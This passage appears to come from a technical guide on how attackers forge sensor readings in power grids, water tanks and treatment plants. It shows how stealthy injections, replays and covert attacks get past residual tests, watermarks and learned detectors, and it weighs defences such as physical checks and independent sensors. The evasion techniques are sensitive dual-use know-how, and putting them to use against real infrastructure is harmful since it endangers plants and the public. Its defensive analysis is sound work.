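The list x contains the n unknown quantities that make up the state, z contains the readings of m meters, and e contains the meters' small errors. H is a table of numbers with a row for each meter and a column for each unknown. Multiplying H by x gives the readings that perfect meters would show.

Suppose two pipes carry flows of 3 and 4 litres a second and join into one. Each of the two has a meter, and a third meter measures the combined flow, so the true readings are 3, 4 and 7. The rows of H are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

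The control centre uses least squares to find the flows, x̂, whose predicted readings, Hx̂, are closest to the actual readings, z. The residual is the difference between them, z − Hx̂. An alarm sounds if the length of the residual (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a threshold.

If someone raises only the first reading by 2, the centre receives 5, 4 and 7, and no pair of flows fits all three. The best fit is 4⅓ and 3⅓, which predicts a joint flow of 7⅔. Each reading therefore differs from its fitted value by ⅔, and the length of the residual is √(3 × (⅔)²) = 2/√3, or about 1.15.

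*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) explains how engineers choose the threshold. They decide how many false alarms they can accept, then calculate the threshold from the meters' normal errors, using a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. If the errors of the three flow meters have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the operators accept a false alarm in 5% of tests, the threshold is 0.98. Raising the reading by 2 leaves a residual of 1.15, which sets off the alarm. Raising it by 1 would leave 0.58, apart from the meters' own errors, and would probably pass.

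### Changes that leave the residual alone

If the forger instead reports 5, 4 and 9, the readings fit flows of 5 and 4 exactly, so the residual is zero and the centre accepts 5 as the first flow.

Liu and colleagues prove that this works in general. The forger picks any error c for the estimate and adds a = Hc to the readings. With equally accurate meters, the least-squares estimate is x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz, so the forged readings give

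new estimate = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

new residual = (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate moves by exactly c and the residual doesn't change. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold that rejected the forged readings would also have rejected the true ones. The forger doesn't need to know the true flows, since the same a works for any flows.

The same equation shows which meters to protect. For the three meters, a is (c₁, c₂, c₁ + c₂). If nobody can alter the first and third meters, then c₁ = 0 and c₁ + c₂ = 0, so c₂ must also be zero and no such attack is possible. Protecting only the third meter is not enough, because the forger could still report 5, 2 and 7.

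In general, the protected meters must determine the whole state by themselves, which takes at least n meters. Liu and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters can always construct an undetectable change. In the example with two flows, any two meters are enough.

### Simulated power grids

A carefully chosen set of meters can be much smaller. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on five standard test grids. The unknowns were the voltage angles at the buses, the points where lines, generators and consumers connect.

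| Buses | Unknowns | Meters | Meters that always suffice | Smallest set found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 27 | 20 | 4 |
| 14 | 13 | 54 | 42 | 4 |
| 30 | 29 | 112 | 84 | 4 |
| 118 | 117 | 490 | 374 | 4 |
| 300 | 299 | 1,122 | 824 | 4 |

The number is 4 because a bus at the end of a single line affects only four meters. At each end of the line, one meter measures the power entering or leaving the grid and another measures the flow along the line. An attack on those four meters distorts the picture of one bus at the edge of the grid, so the number alone is a poor measure of how much harm the attacker could do.

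More ambitious attacks need more meters. In the 300-bus grid, the attacker needed at most 27 meters to shift the estimate for any single bus by a chosen amount, if errors in the other estimates didn't matter. Changing the estimates for ten chosen buses took between 55 and 140 meters. An attacker who can't choose which meters to control is much less likely to succeed. When the attacker controlled a random 30% of the meters, the chance that any undetectable attack existed was about 0.6 in the 300-bus grid and 0.1 in the 118-bus grid.

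### How much the attacker must know

The attack may be hard to carry out because few attackers know H, which depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical impedance. Liu and colleagues concede that power companies usually keep this information secret and that altering meters is also difficult. But they point out that a commercial mapping system covered every power plant and major substation in North America. Such a map would show the connections, though not necessarily the impedances.

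The same algebra shows that a forger whose version of H is slightly wrong can still avoid detection, but only for attacks up to a certain size. The forged readings leave some extra residual, which grows in proportion to the error c. Suppose the joint flow meter always reads 10% low and the control centre allows for this, but the forger doesn't know. The forger adds 2, 0 and 2 to the readings, when adding 2, 0 and 1.8 would have left no extra residual. This produces a residual of only 0.12, and the forger could shift the first flow by nearly 16 before reaching the threshold of 0.98.

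Liu and colleagues also tested only the DC model, a linear approximation of the grid. The more accurate AC model is nonlinear, so an attack calculated from H would generally leave a residual. *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021) concerns attackers who face the AC model and lack the network's parameters. Keeping H secret therefore seems a weaker defence than protecting a few meters from tampering.

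### Replay and steady operation

The residual test checks readings from one moment at a time. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) calls this a static monitor and compares it with a dynamic monitor, which also uses a model of how the process changes. For the water tank with one gauge, a static monitor cannot detect a false reading, since any level is possible at a given moment. A dynamic monitor can compare the readings with its model, in which the level rises by 5 cm a minute with the pump on and falls by 5 cm a minute with it off.

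Replaying recorded readings can also get past a dynamic monitor, which predicts each reading from earlier readings and the controller's commands. During a replay, the earlier readings also come from the recording, so after a while the predictions fit the recording as well as they did when it was made. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (Chen, Cecilia and colleagues, 2026) cites the classic result that, for linear systems under certain stability conditions, the detection rate during a replay falls to the false alarm rate. It shows that the same kind of detector can also fail for nonlinear systems.

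Suppose the forger starts the tank recording at a bad moment, with the pump on but the recorded level falling from 1.2 m. The level's rate of change is wrong by 10 cm a minute, so a dynamic monitor should sound an alarm. But when the recorded level reaches 0.8 m after eight minutes, the controller tries to start the pump, which is already running. From then on the pump follows the recording, and the mismatch disappears. The forger can avoid the mismatch entirely by waiting to start the recording until the pump's state matches it.

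Bruno Sinopoli of Carnegie Mellon University, in an abstract for CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, compares a replay attack to intruders recording a security video and playing it back during a break-in. The attacker needs no model of the process, but the process must be running steadily, which is why Stuxnet waited before recording. *Chaotic Masking Protocol for Secure Communication and Attack Detection in Remote Estimation* (2024) includes a proof for the simplest case, a linear process without noise. If the process has settled and the estimate is correct, the difference between readings and predictions stays at exactly zero throughout the replay.

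According to *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021), the usual detector is useless against a replay if the mismatch between the predictions and the recording dies out by itself, as in the tank. If the mismatch grows instead, the detector will catch any replay that lasts long enough.

A recording also can't respond to new commands. If an operator stops the tank's pump by hand and the displayed level keeps rising, the reading is false. Watermarks, which are small random changes to the commands, automate this test.

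### Covert attacks

An attacker with a model of the process can remove that weakness. *A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems* (Smith, 2011) describes an attacker who can alter both the commands sent to the process and the readings sent back. In the simplest version, the attacker adds a signal to the commands, calculates its effect on the process and subtracts that effect from the readings.

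If the process is linear and the attacker's model of it is exact, the controller receives the same readings it would have received without the attack. These include the true noise, the true disturbances and the correct response to every command, so the controller cannot detect the attack by sending a test signal. The attacker needs to know how the process works but doesn't need to know anything about the controller.

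Smith simulated this on two irrigation canals with sluice gates. The attacker lowered the water in the first canal by 0.1 m while the controller's reading stayed at the required level. When the controller raised the required level from 0.64 to 0.94 m, the reading rose with it, but the real level rose only to 0.84 m. The only trace was a 10-minute deviation of 0.03 m in the second canal's reading when the attack began. Smith thinks noise and small disturbances would hide this deviation, although the disturbance in the same simulation moved the first canal's level by only about 0.02 m. A monitor might detect the deviation in a canal with little noise or disturbance.

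For the tank, the attacker could close the drain and subtract 5 cm from the reading for every minute that passes. The tank overflows after 38 minutes, as it did with the replayed cycle, but now the display also reacts correctly if the operator stops the pump by hand.

### The condition for an undetectable attack

Pasqualetti and colleagues cover all these attacks with one definition. An attack is undetectable if the process, starting from some state and running normally, could have produced the same readings. In symbols,

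y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at all times t

The left side is the reading at time t if the process starts in state x₁ under the attack u, and the right side is the reading if it starts in x₂ with no attack. A monitor that receives only the readings can't distinguish the two cases, whatever program it runs.

For a linear process, they turn this into a condition that an engineer can check. (It appears here in its simpler form, without the extra matrix they include for networks.) The process obeys dx/dt = Ax + Bu and y = Cx + Du, where B describes how the attacker can influence the process and D which readings the attacker can change. An undetectable attack exists exactly if there are a number s, a state x other than zero and an attack g for which

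(sI − A)x − Bg = 0 and Cx + Dg = 0

The state x is a deviation from what the monitor expects, and s is the rate at which it grows or shrinks. The left equation requires that the process can move in this way, and the right equation requires that the deviation does not appear in the readings.

In the tank, let x be the real level minus the level the monitor expects. The monitor already allows for the pump and drain, so a deviation stays constant and A = 0. For a forger who can change only the reading, B = 0 and C = D = 1. The condition becomes sx = 0 and x + g = 0, so s must be zero and g must be −x. The forger can therefore hide only a constant offset. A tank at 2.5 m whose gauge reads 1.5 m too low produces the same readings as a tank at 1.0 m.

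An offset that grows by a centimetre a minute fails the condition, so an operator with a stopwatch could notice the two gauges drifting together. But if the forger can also change the flow through the drain, the condition becomes sx − g₁ = 0 and x + g₂ = 0, which has a solution for every s. The forger can then change the real level in any way, as in the covert attack.

The definition assumes that the monitor isn't given the starting state. A monitor that was already running would detect a 1.5 m jump in the reading, so the forger would have to introduce the offset during maintenance, or slowly enough to hide it in the noise.

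Pasqualetti and colleagues also prove that test signals don't affect whether an undetectable attack exists, even if the attacker doesn't know the signals. They conclude that replay, which test signals can expose, is not the worst case. *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, by Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, recommends active tests because passive detection can fail against attackers with a model of the system and access to some channels. The papers seem to reach different conclusions because Pasqualetti and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about the process, while most real attackers know less.

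*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) classifies attacks by what the attacker knows about the system, can read and can disrupt. The same three questions separate the attacks described so far:

| Attack | Knowledge needed | Signals to read | Signals to change | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding Hc | H | None | Every meter that Hc affects | Protected meters that determine the state alone |
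| Replay | When the process is steady | The readings, to record them | The readings | A command that the recording doesn't answer |
| Covert attack | An accurate model of the process | None in the simplest version | Commands and readings | A reading outside the attacker's reach |

### How many sensors may be false

These calculations require the defender to know which signals an attacker can reach. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) assumes only that at most q sensors send false reports. The attacker may choose any q sensors and make them report anything, but can't switch to others later.

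Suppose two of a tank's four gauges read 1.0 m and the other two read 2.5 m. If up to two gauges may be false, either pair could be the false one, and no calculation can determine which. A fifth gauge would identify the true level, because three gauges would then agree and at least one of them must be genuine. In general, if up to q gauges may be false, finding the true level requires 2q + 1 gauges. Detecting that something is wrong requires only q + 1, because at least one gauge is then genuine and its reading will differ from any false level.

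Fawzi and colleagues extend this argument to any linear system. If no more than 2q sensors would at some time give different readings for two different states, the attacker can make those states look the same. By falsifying half of these sensors in one state and the other half in the other, the attacker ensures that the control room receives identical readings in both. If more than 2q sensors would differ for every pair of states, the control room can always recover the true state.

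Engineers usually express this as sparse observability, a term from *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013). A system is observable if its sensors' readings over time determine its state.

| Aim | The state must stay observable after removing | Sensors for one constant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Detect up to q false sensors | Any q sensors | q + 1 |
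| Recover the state despite them | Any 2q sensors | 2q + 1 |

The three flow meters meet the condition for detecting one false meter, because any two of them determine both flows. They don't meet the condition for recovery. The readings 5, 4 and 7 could mean that the first meter is false and the flows are 3 and 4, that the second is false and the flows are 5 and 2, or that the third is false and the flows are 5 and 4. The least-squares answer of 4⅓ and 3⅓ matches none of these.

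A fourth meter that measures the difference between the flows would help. If the flows are 3 and 4, it reads −1, which fits only the explanation in which the first meter is false.

*Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025) applies the condition for detection to a system that encrypts its readings. The encryption automatically discloses the residual, so a computer without the secret key can check for false sensors. Encryption protects the readings from eavesdroppers, but the system still needs the same number of spare sensors.

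If the attacker can also change commands, the defender needs a stronger property called sparse strong observability. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) defines this property and proves that it is necessary and sufficient.

Fawzi and colleagues prove that no system can recover from false readings in half or more of its sensors, but that almost all linear systems can recover from any smaller number. "Almost all" is meant in the mathematical sense, which can mislead because engineered systems are often among the exceptions. Their example is a 14-bus power grid with 35 sensors. A typical linear system with that many sensors could tolerate 17 false ones, but in this grid only one sensor measures a generator's rotor angle directly, and the state is not observable without it. A false reading from that sensor alone is enough to prevent recovery, so they excluded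 it from their simulated attacks.

A better controller can't get around these limits. Fawzi and colleagues show that if a controller can stabilise the process quickly enough despite q false sensors, the state can also be recovered from the readings.

### The cost of the calculation

The true state can be hard to find even when it is known to be recoverable. The best method looks for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the readings. If four of 35 sensors are false, there are 52,360 possible sets, and if 12 are false, there are more than 834 million. Fawzi and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Even calculating how many false sensors a system can tolerate may require testing 2ᵖ combinations for p sensors.

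Their faster method minimises the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of false sensors. For several gauges on one tank, this gives the median reading. If three gauges read 1.0 m and two read 2.5 m, the median is 1.0 m, while least squares would give the average, 1.6 m.

The shortcut can fail where the full search succeeds. Suppose the four flow meters read 3, 4, 9 and −1, and only the joint flow reading is false. The full search finds flows of 3 and 4 with one false meter. But the discrepancies add up to 2 both for those flows and for flows of 4 and 5, so the shortcut can't distinguish between the two pairs.

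In simulations on the 14-bus grid, the faster method recovered the state every time with up to four false sensors and in more than 90% of cases with up to 12. But the false sensors were chosen at random, and an attacker would look for combinations that make the method fail. In theory, the state of a randomly generated system with 20 sensors can typically be recovered with up to nine false ones, but the method was fully reliable only up to five.

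Other researchers have reduced the amount of computation needed in special cases. Shoukry and Tabuada run parts of their algorithm only when certain events trigger them. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (2021) splits the state into parts. A computer can reconstruct some of these parts efficiently even under attack, but others still take much more computation.

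### Noise and constant offsets

The exact conditions hold only for perfect sensors. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) therefore aims to detect only attacks large enough to affect the estimate. If two of five tank gauges are forged, the median still lies between the lowest and highest genuine readings. If the genuine gauges are accurate to 2 cm, the forger cannot move the median more than 2 cm from the true level. In a larger system the error can be greater, because the remaining sensors may determine some quantity only weakly.

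Noise also gives the attacker more options. Pasqualetti and colleagues observe that every attack that is undetectable without noise stays undetectable with it, and that an attacker can send false signals that resemble the noise.

Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Sparsity in control problems*. They consider the theory well established when there is time to collect a batch of readings, but less complete for programs that must estimate the state from each new reading as it arrives. They list noise and nonlinear processes among the open problems.

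Waiting for more readings doesn't help by itself, since each new reading from a false sensor may contain a new error. Ballotta and colleagues explain that even a constant error can be impossible to separate from the state if part of the state stays constant when left alone. The tank's level does, so with one gauge an offset of −1.5 m remains hidden however long the operator watches. Extra gauges can reveal it if few enough of them are false.

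### If q is wrong

The number q is an assumption about the attacker, and it can't be confirmed from the readings. If someone makes three of the tank's five gauges agree on a false level, a method designed for two false gauges identifies the two genuine ones as false, much as the controller with three gauges discarded its only accurate one. The method gives no warning, because a result of two false gauges fits its assumption.

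*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) applies the same condition to safety monitors for controllers that use machine learning in mobile phone networks. It notes that an attack may degrade an estimate gradually but make a safety guarantee fail all at once. If a monitor cuts the tank's pump when the estimated level reaches 2.5 m, the estimate can be wrong by up to 0.5 m before the tank overflows. The error stays within a few centimetres when two of five gauges are false, but with three the forger can choose any error, and the monitor can no longer guarantee that the tank won't overflow.

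Counting sensors is also misleading if one person can change several of them. Suppose one technician services two of the tank's gauges and another services the other three. If either technician might be dishonest and the two groups disagree, nobody can tell which group's readings are false. The condition for recovery still works if the engineer removes any two *groups* instead of any 2q sensors, but here that leaves no gauges. Three gauges, each serviced by a different technician, would be better than these five because one dishonest technician could falsify only one gauge and the other two would agree.

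## Choosing independent measurements and physical checks

Every defence against false feedback, including the three separately serviced gauges, depends on something the adversary cannot reach. An engineer can compare defences by identifying what that is in each case.

| Defence | What the adversary must be unable to do | How it fails on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Signed readings | Use the signing key, or change what the sensor measures | Someone forges the level inside the device that signs it |
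| Physical check | Change all the readings that the check compares | Someone forges the flow readings to match the level |
| Random signal in the commands | Produce readings that respond to the signal | Someone adds a slow drift to the true readings |
| Sensor outside the control network | Reach that sensor, its cable or its display | The same technician services it and the main gauge |

### Signed readings

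If the tank's gauge signs each reading with a secret key, an intruder on the cable can't replace 2.5 m with 0.9 m, because the controller will reject the altered message. The signature proves which device sent the reading and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the water is at that level.

Signing the data sent to the operators' screens at Natanz would have made no difference, because Stuxnet's code ran inside the genuine controller, which would have signed the 21-second recording like any other data. Signed and time-stamped readings from the pressure sensors could have exposed the recording, but only if a computer other than the infected controller had checked them. Such readings would not have exposed the false calibration that Langner assumes, because a miscalibrated sensor signs its wrong readings too.

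Satellite navigation has a similar gap. Since 24 July 2025, receivers have been able to check that Galileo's navigation messages, which contain the satellites' orbits and clock corrections, are genuine. The service, called OSNMA, adds a short code that depends on the data and on a key that the satellites release only later. The receiver stores the data and the code, waits for the key and repeats the calculation. Anyone can calculate a valid code once the key is out, so the receiver needs a roughly correct clock that doesn't depend on the signal it is checking, to confirm that the code arrived before then.

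According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), all trucks and buses newly registered in the EU since December 2025 must have a tachograph (the device that records driving times) with OSNMA. The centre also acknowledges that OSNMA does not prevent spoofing. Simon (2026), in *OSNMA definition, status and future developments*, quotes the official definition, under which OSNMA only improves the chance of detecting spoofing "at data level".

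OSNMA doesn't protect the signals' arrival times. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GalSAS-SDR-SIM*, explain that an attacker can keep the genuine messages and change only the timing, so the receiver accepts the data but calculates a false position. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) lists several replay attacks that remain possible.

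A second service, the Signal Authentication Service (SAS), should close much of this gap. On one of Galileo's frequencies, SAS encrypts the code that receivers match to measure arrival times. The check has three steps:

1. The service centre picks short fragments of the future encrypted code, encrypts them again with keys that OSNMA has yet to release, and publishes them online.
2. The receiver downloads these files and records the raw signal at the moments when the fragments are due.
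3. Once OSNMA releases the key, the receiver decrypts each fragment and looks for it in the recording.

If the fragment appears at the expected time, the signal originated at the satellite, because a forger could not have generated the fragment in advance. But a forger could still receive the encrypted signals and immediately rebroadcast them with the genuine code intact. A receiver whose clock was too inaccurate to reveal the delay might then mistake the position of the forger's antenna for its own.

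Galileo's Signal Authentication Service (SAS) is not yet operational. On 16 September 2026, five satellites broadcast the encrypted signal over Europe for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands calculated their positions from it, according to ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026). EUSPA's *Galileo achieves first-ever civil authenticated GNSS position using Signal Authentication Service (SAS)* (2026) describes this as the first civil position with both data and ranging authenticated. Validation is due in 2027. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* gives 2026 as the target for encrypting the signal on all but three Galileo satellites.

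SAS will help a crew that wants to know where its ship is, but it won't stop crews under sanctions from broadcasting a false position, because they can ignore the position their receiver gives.

### A volume balance for the tank

Physical checks compare readings that physics ties together. For a water tank, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, use the balance of volumes:

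new level = old level + (volume in − volume out) / area of the base

Suppose the example tank has a flow meter on its inlet and another on its drain. If someone freezes the level reading at 0.9 m while the pump runs, the level calculated from the flow meters is 0.95 m after one minute and 1.0 m after two. A check that raises the alarm when the reading and the calculated level differ by more than 5 cm does so during the second minute, about 40 minutes before the tank overflows.

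A slow drift is much harder to catch. Suppose the forger makes the gauge under-read by another 1 mm every minute. Over a 16-minute cycle the discrepancy grows by 16 mm, or 0.032 cubic metres. The pump delivers 1.6 cubic metres in that time, so an inlet meter that reads 2% too high would cause the same discrepancy. If the meter is accurate to 2%, the check has to tolerate a discrepancy of this size. The controller keeps the reading below 1.2 m, but the real level peaks slightly higher in each cycle and reaches the rim after 30 hours.

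An engineer could run the check only while the pump is off, when the inlet meter doesn't matter. The drift then equals 2% of the drain flow, so the drain meter's error would have to be less than 2%.

If the forger can also change the flow readings, the balance can't show whether the level reading is true. They can lower the reported inflow to match the false level, or replay all three readings from a day when the tank was in balance.

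### Adding up small discrepancies

How the check uses the discrepancies also matters. The simplest test checks each new reading separately. Suppose it raises an alarm if the change in the reported level over a minute differs by more than 2 cm from the change the flow meters imply. A forger can then lower the reading by a further 2 cm every minute without setting off the alarm, and the tank overflows after 90 minutes.

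A cumulative test keeps a running total, adding the size of each minute's discrepancy and subtracting an allowance for normal errors. The total can't fall below zero. With an allowance of 0.2 cm and an alarm above 5 cm, the same forger sets off the alarm in the third minute. To stay hidden, the forger can raise the total to 5 cm and then add only 0.2 cm of discrepancy a minute, so the overflow takes about 14.5 hours. The allowance can't be much smaller, because a 2% error in the inlet meter amounts to 0.2 cm a minute while the pump runs.

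Urbina and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and always stays just below that threshold. The detection rate for such an attacker is zero by definition, so they measure how far the attacker can push the process in a given time and compare that distance with the average time between false alarms. Most of the earlier work they reviewed used the simpler test, which did worse in their experiments.

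Both tests were tried on a real tank in a water treatment testbed. The controller closed the inlet when the reading reached 0.8 m, and the tank overflowed at 1.1 m, so to cause a spill an attacker had to make the reading 0.3 m too low without being detected. With the simple test, undetected attacks could spill a lot of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became frequent. The cumulative test prevented a spill at a threshold that gave about one false alarm every 170 minutes.

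Urbina and colleagues consider that rate tolerable, but it means more than eight false alarms a day for a single tank. The estimate is also rough, because they ran the plant without attacks for only eight hours, long enough for about three false alarms.

The quality of the model matters too. In the same plant, water with a pH below 5 damages the filter membranes. A hidden attacker needed less than three minutes to bring the pH that low against two of the models and more than five against the most detailed one, but no model prevented it indefinitely. Such a check gives the operators time, and it is useful only if something else reveals the error within that time.

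### Two contests at a treatment plant

Urbina and colleagues designed their own attacks, whereas *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (Adepu and Mathur, 2018) reports attacks that other people chose. In 2016 and 2017, teams from companies and universities attacked SWaT, a room-sized water treatment plant in Singapore, while it was running. Some attackers were allowed inside the plant and could reprogram its controllers, and all of them could read about the defences beforehand.

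The defence consisted of physical invariants, including the volume balance for each tank and a requirement that a certain pump be off whenever the pressure at the filter exceeded a limit.

| Contest | Where the checks ran | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | In the controllers | 10 of 18 |
| 2017 | In the controllers | 21 of 31 |
| 2017 | On a computer that read the plant's data archive | 24 of 31 |

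Six of the eight attacks missed in 2016 did not disturb the process. One, for example, turned the operators' screen grey, which the operators would notice but a volume balance would not detect. The other two succeeded because the checks didn't cover filter cleaning or water chemistry.

In 2017, both versions used the same invariants. The version at the archive caught three more attacks because those attacks altered only the archived data, which the controllers never received. Both versions missed seven attacks. Four of these interrupted the sensor inputs for a few seconds, during which the controllers kept the last values they had received. The checks also used these stored values, so they found nothing wrong. The speed display at Natanz probably showed old values for a similar reason. Checking the age of each reading would have helped in both cases if the time stamp came from the sensor.

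The contests show that simple invariants catch many attacks by people who have only a few hours to prepare, but they are weaker evidence about attackers who have months. Checks in different parts of a plant can also support one another. *Distributed Detection of Single-Stage Multipoint Cyber Attacks in a Water Treatment Plant* (2016) describes attacks that falsify several readings in one stage at once. The controller of a neighbouring stage could still detect them from the water flowing between the stages, though the method had limits.

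### Detectors that learn from data

Writing invariants requires knowledge of the plant, so many researchers have instead built detectors that learn what normal readings look like. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) tested four of these detectors with crude forgeries. One forgery held every reading at its average value, and another replayed recorded readings. The percentages are the share of attack readings each detector flagged.

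| What the detector compares | Without forgery | Constant values | Full replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tank level over time | 63% | 6% | 7% |
| Rules that link many sensors | 47% | 0.05% | 1% |
| One pressure over time | 28% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Three sensors, each at two moments | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The second detector failed to flag the constant values because many of its rules apply only when something in the plant changes, and every reading was frozen. A person looking at the same flat lines would probably have become suspicious.

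The last detector did better because it looked at several sensors and at how their readings changed over time. When Erba and Tippenhauer removed either feature, some constant forgeries reduced its detection rate to zero. The rate was still 77% when they replayed data from two of its three sensors. However, the test was easy because it used simulated data and only three sensors. Erba and Tippenhauer also had to rebuild two of the other detectors from their published descriptions, and could not reproduce the original results of one of them on SWaT.

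Replaying recorded readings often fails to hide an attack if the attacker controls only part of the plant. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) tested this on a simulated water network with 43 readings. The attacker had to replay 40 of them before the attack became harder to detect. When the attacker replayed fewer, the recorded readings contradicted the true ones and raised more alarms than the attack alone.

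Attackers who calculate their forgeries need to change far fewer readings. At WADI, a water distribution testbed with 82 readings, an attacker who knew the detector and could test forgeries against it cut the detection rate from 68% to 12% by changing four readings. An attacker who knew little about the detector, but controlled every reading and had recorded 16 hours of normal operation, cut the rate to 24%. In a live trial there, the detector caught four of five manipulations of the process, but none when Erba and colleagues concealed them by changing all the readings it received.

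Another approach identifies each sensor by its noise. According to an abstract in the research archive CPS-VO, this method recognised many sensors at SWaT and WADI with over 90% accuracy and detected some attacks designed to stay below the thresholds of statistical alarms. It should expose invented readings, but a recording of the real sensor would probably pass because it contains the sensor's own noise.

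Published scores for such detectors should be read with care because they can depend heavily on the scoring rule. *SRLR* (2025), a more recent paper on detecting attacks on controllers, compares several detectors. One of them, OmniAnomaly, scores 0.72 under one rule and 0.99 under another, where a score of 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms.

### Random signals in the commands

In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed watermarks as a defence against replay. The controller adds a small random signal to each command:

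command sent = command needed + random signal

The process responds to the whole command, so the true readings contain a trace of the random signal. The detector has access to this signal and accounts for it when predicting the readings. During a replay, the readings contain the trace of an older, unrelated random signal, so the predictions are wrong and the residual grows.

The tank's pump is either on or off, so the watermark could consist of short pauses at random moments. If the controller stops the pump for a minute while the water is rising, the real level falls by 5 cm, while a recording of a normal run shows it rising by 5 cm. With a gauge accurate to 2 cm, one such pause exposes the replay. A ten-second pause makes a difference of only 1.7 cm, so the controller would need several to detect the replay reliably.

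A stronger watermark reveals a replay sooner but disturbs the process more, even when no one is attacking. *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016) measures both effects in a simulation. The watermark kept the statistical evidence of a replay from fading to zero. Both the minimum level of evidence and the control cost, which combines how far the process strays and how hard the actuators work, rose in proportion to the watermark's strength. The watermark in the example raised this cost by 40%. Real equipment may also wear out. Urbina and colleagues avoided switching their testbed's pumps on and off quickly because it would have damaged the pumps.

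In *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2018) look for the best compromise when the operator doesn't know exactly how the process behaves and has to learn this as it runs. In *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Goyal, Somarakis and colleagues (2022) design the controller and the watermark together, so that the controller makes up for some of the disturbance.

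Three kinds of attacker can defeat a watermark:

- Someone with an accurate model who can read the commands can fake the right response, as in a covert attack.
- Someone who changes the true readings a little, for example by the slow drift of 0.001 m a minute, leaves the trace of the watermark in them.
- Someone inside the controller can switch off the watermark or the test.

Stuxnet's recording would have failed a watermark test during the overpressure attack, because the legitimate program was still calculating commands. But if the test had been part of the same controller's software, the attackers could have removed it. In the speed attack, the program was not running, so it could not have sent a watermark or checked for one.

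### Sensors outside the control network

An attacker who controls the whole control network can forge all its readings equally easily, so the remaining defence is a measurement that never passes through that network. Erba and Tippenhauer point out that an intruder who replays old video from a public camera cannot change the weather or the daylight, which other people can see for themselves.

SWaT has a monitor that takes readings directly from the sensors, so false or outdated values in the controllers don't affect it. The monitor would still be wrong if someone falsified the sensor readings themselves. To detect that, the plant needs another sensor, preferably one that measures a different quantity.

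A scale under the example tank's supports would do this. Each metre of water weighs two tonnes, so a scale accurate to 50 kg can reveal a level error of 2.5 cm, which the slow drift reaches after 25 minutes. The volume balance could not separate this drift from a meter error even after 30 hours, because flow meter errors add up over time just as the drift does. The scale measures the amount of water afresh each time, so its error does not grow.

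The scale needs its own cable, display and technician. If someone can adjust it remotely through the company network, its independence depends on who can get into that network.

Cheaper measurements often exist already, such as the pump's electricity meter. Adepu and Mathur describe an attack on SWaT in which the level reading stayed at 790 mm while the tank emptied. The pump then ran dry, and the flow meter downstream fell to zero. The pump also became noisy, so a person in the room would have heard the problem before anyone saw it on the level display.

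How often someone needs to check depends on how fast the harm develops. A daily dipstick reading would catch the slow drift, because after 24 hours of drift the true level would still peak at about 2.65 m. It would not help with a frozen reading, which can flood the room in 42 minutes.

### What false alarms cost

Attacks are rare, so most alarms will be false even if a check seldom errs. Suppose a plant runs 1,000 checks a day, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. The plant will average one false alarm a day, or about 3,650 in ten years. If it suffers one attack in that time and a check catches it, only about one alarm in 3,651 is real.

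Test data can hide this problem. In the widely used SWaT data set, about 121 of every 1,000 test readings come from periods under attack and 879 from normal operation. A false alarm rate of 0.1% therefore produces about one false alarm per 1,000 readings. A detector that catches only half the attack readings still looks excellent, because about 60 of its 61 alarms are correct.

A false alarm rate given as a percentage is also hard to interpret without the number of checks. At 0.1%, a check that runs every second gives about 86 false alarms a day, while one that runs daily gives one in almost three years. Urbina and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the average time between false alarms, which operators can compare with the time they have. In the live trial at WADI, the detector raised two false alarms in seven attack-free hours, each lasting ten minutes.

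Requiring two checks to agree sharply reduces the number of false alarms. If the volume balance and the scale each give a false alarm in 0.1% of checks, and their errors are independent, both do so together only about four times in ten years. But a sudden leak or a badly planned repair could upset both at once, and an attacker can prevent the alarm by suppressing either one. A plant could respond to a single alarm by taking another measurement, and act only if that measurement confirms the alarm.

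### Choosing a defence and a safe action

The following questions put the choice in a workable order. The answers are for the tank.

1. How soon does a false reading cause harm? A frozen reading causes an overflow in 42 minutes, and a slow drift in 30 hours.
2. Can anything prevent the harm whatever the reading? The float switch at 2.5 m can prevent an overflow, so it should come first.
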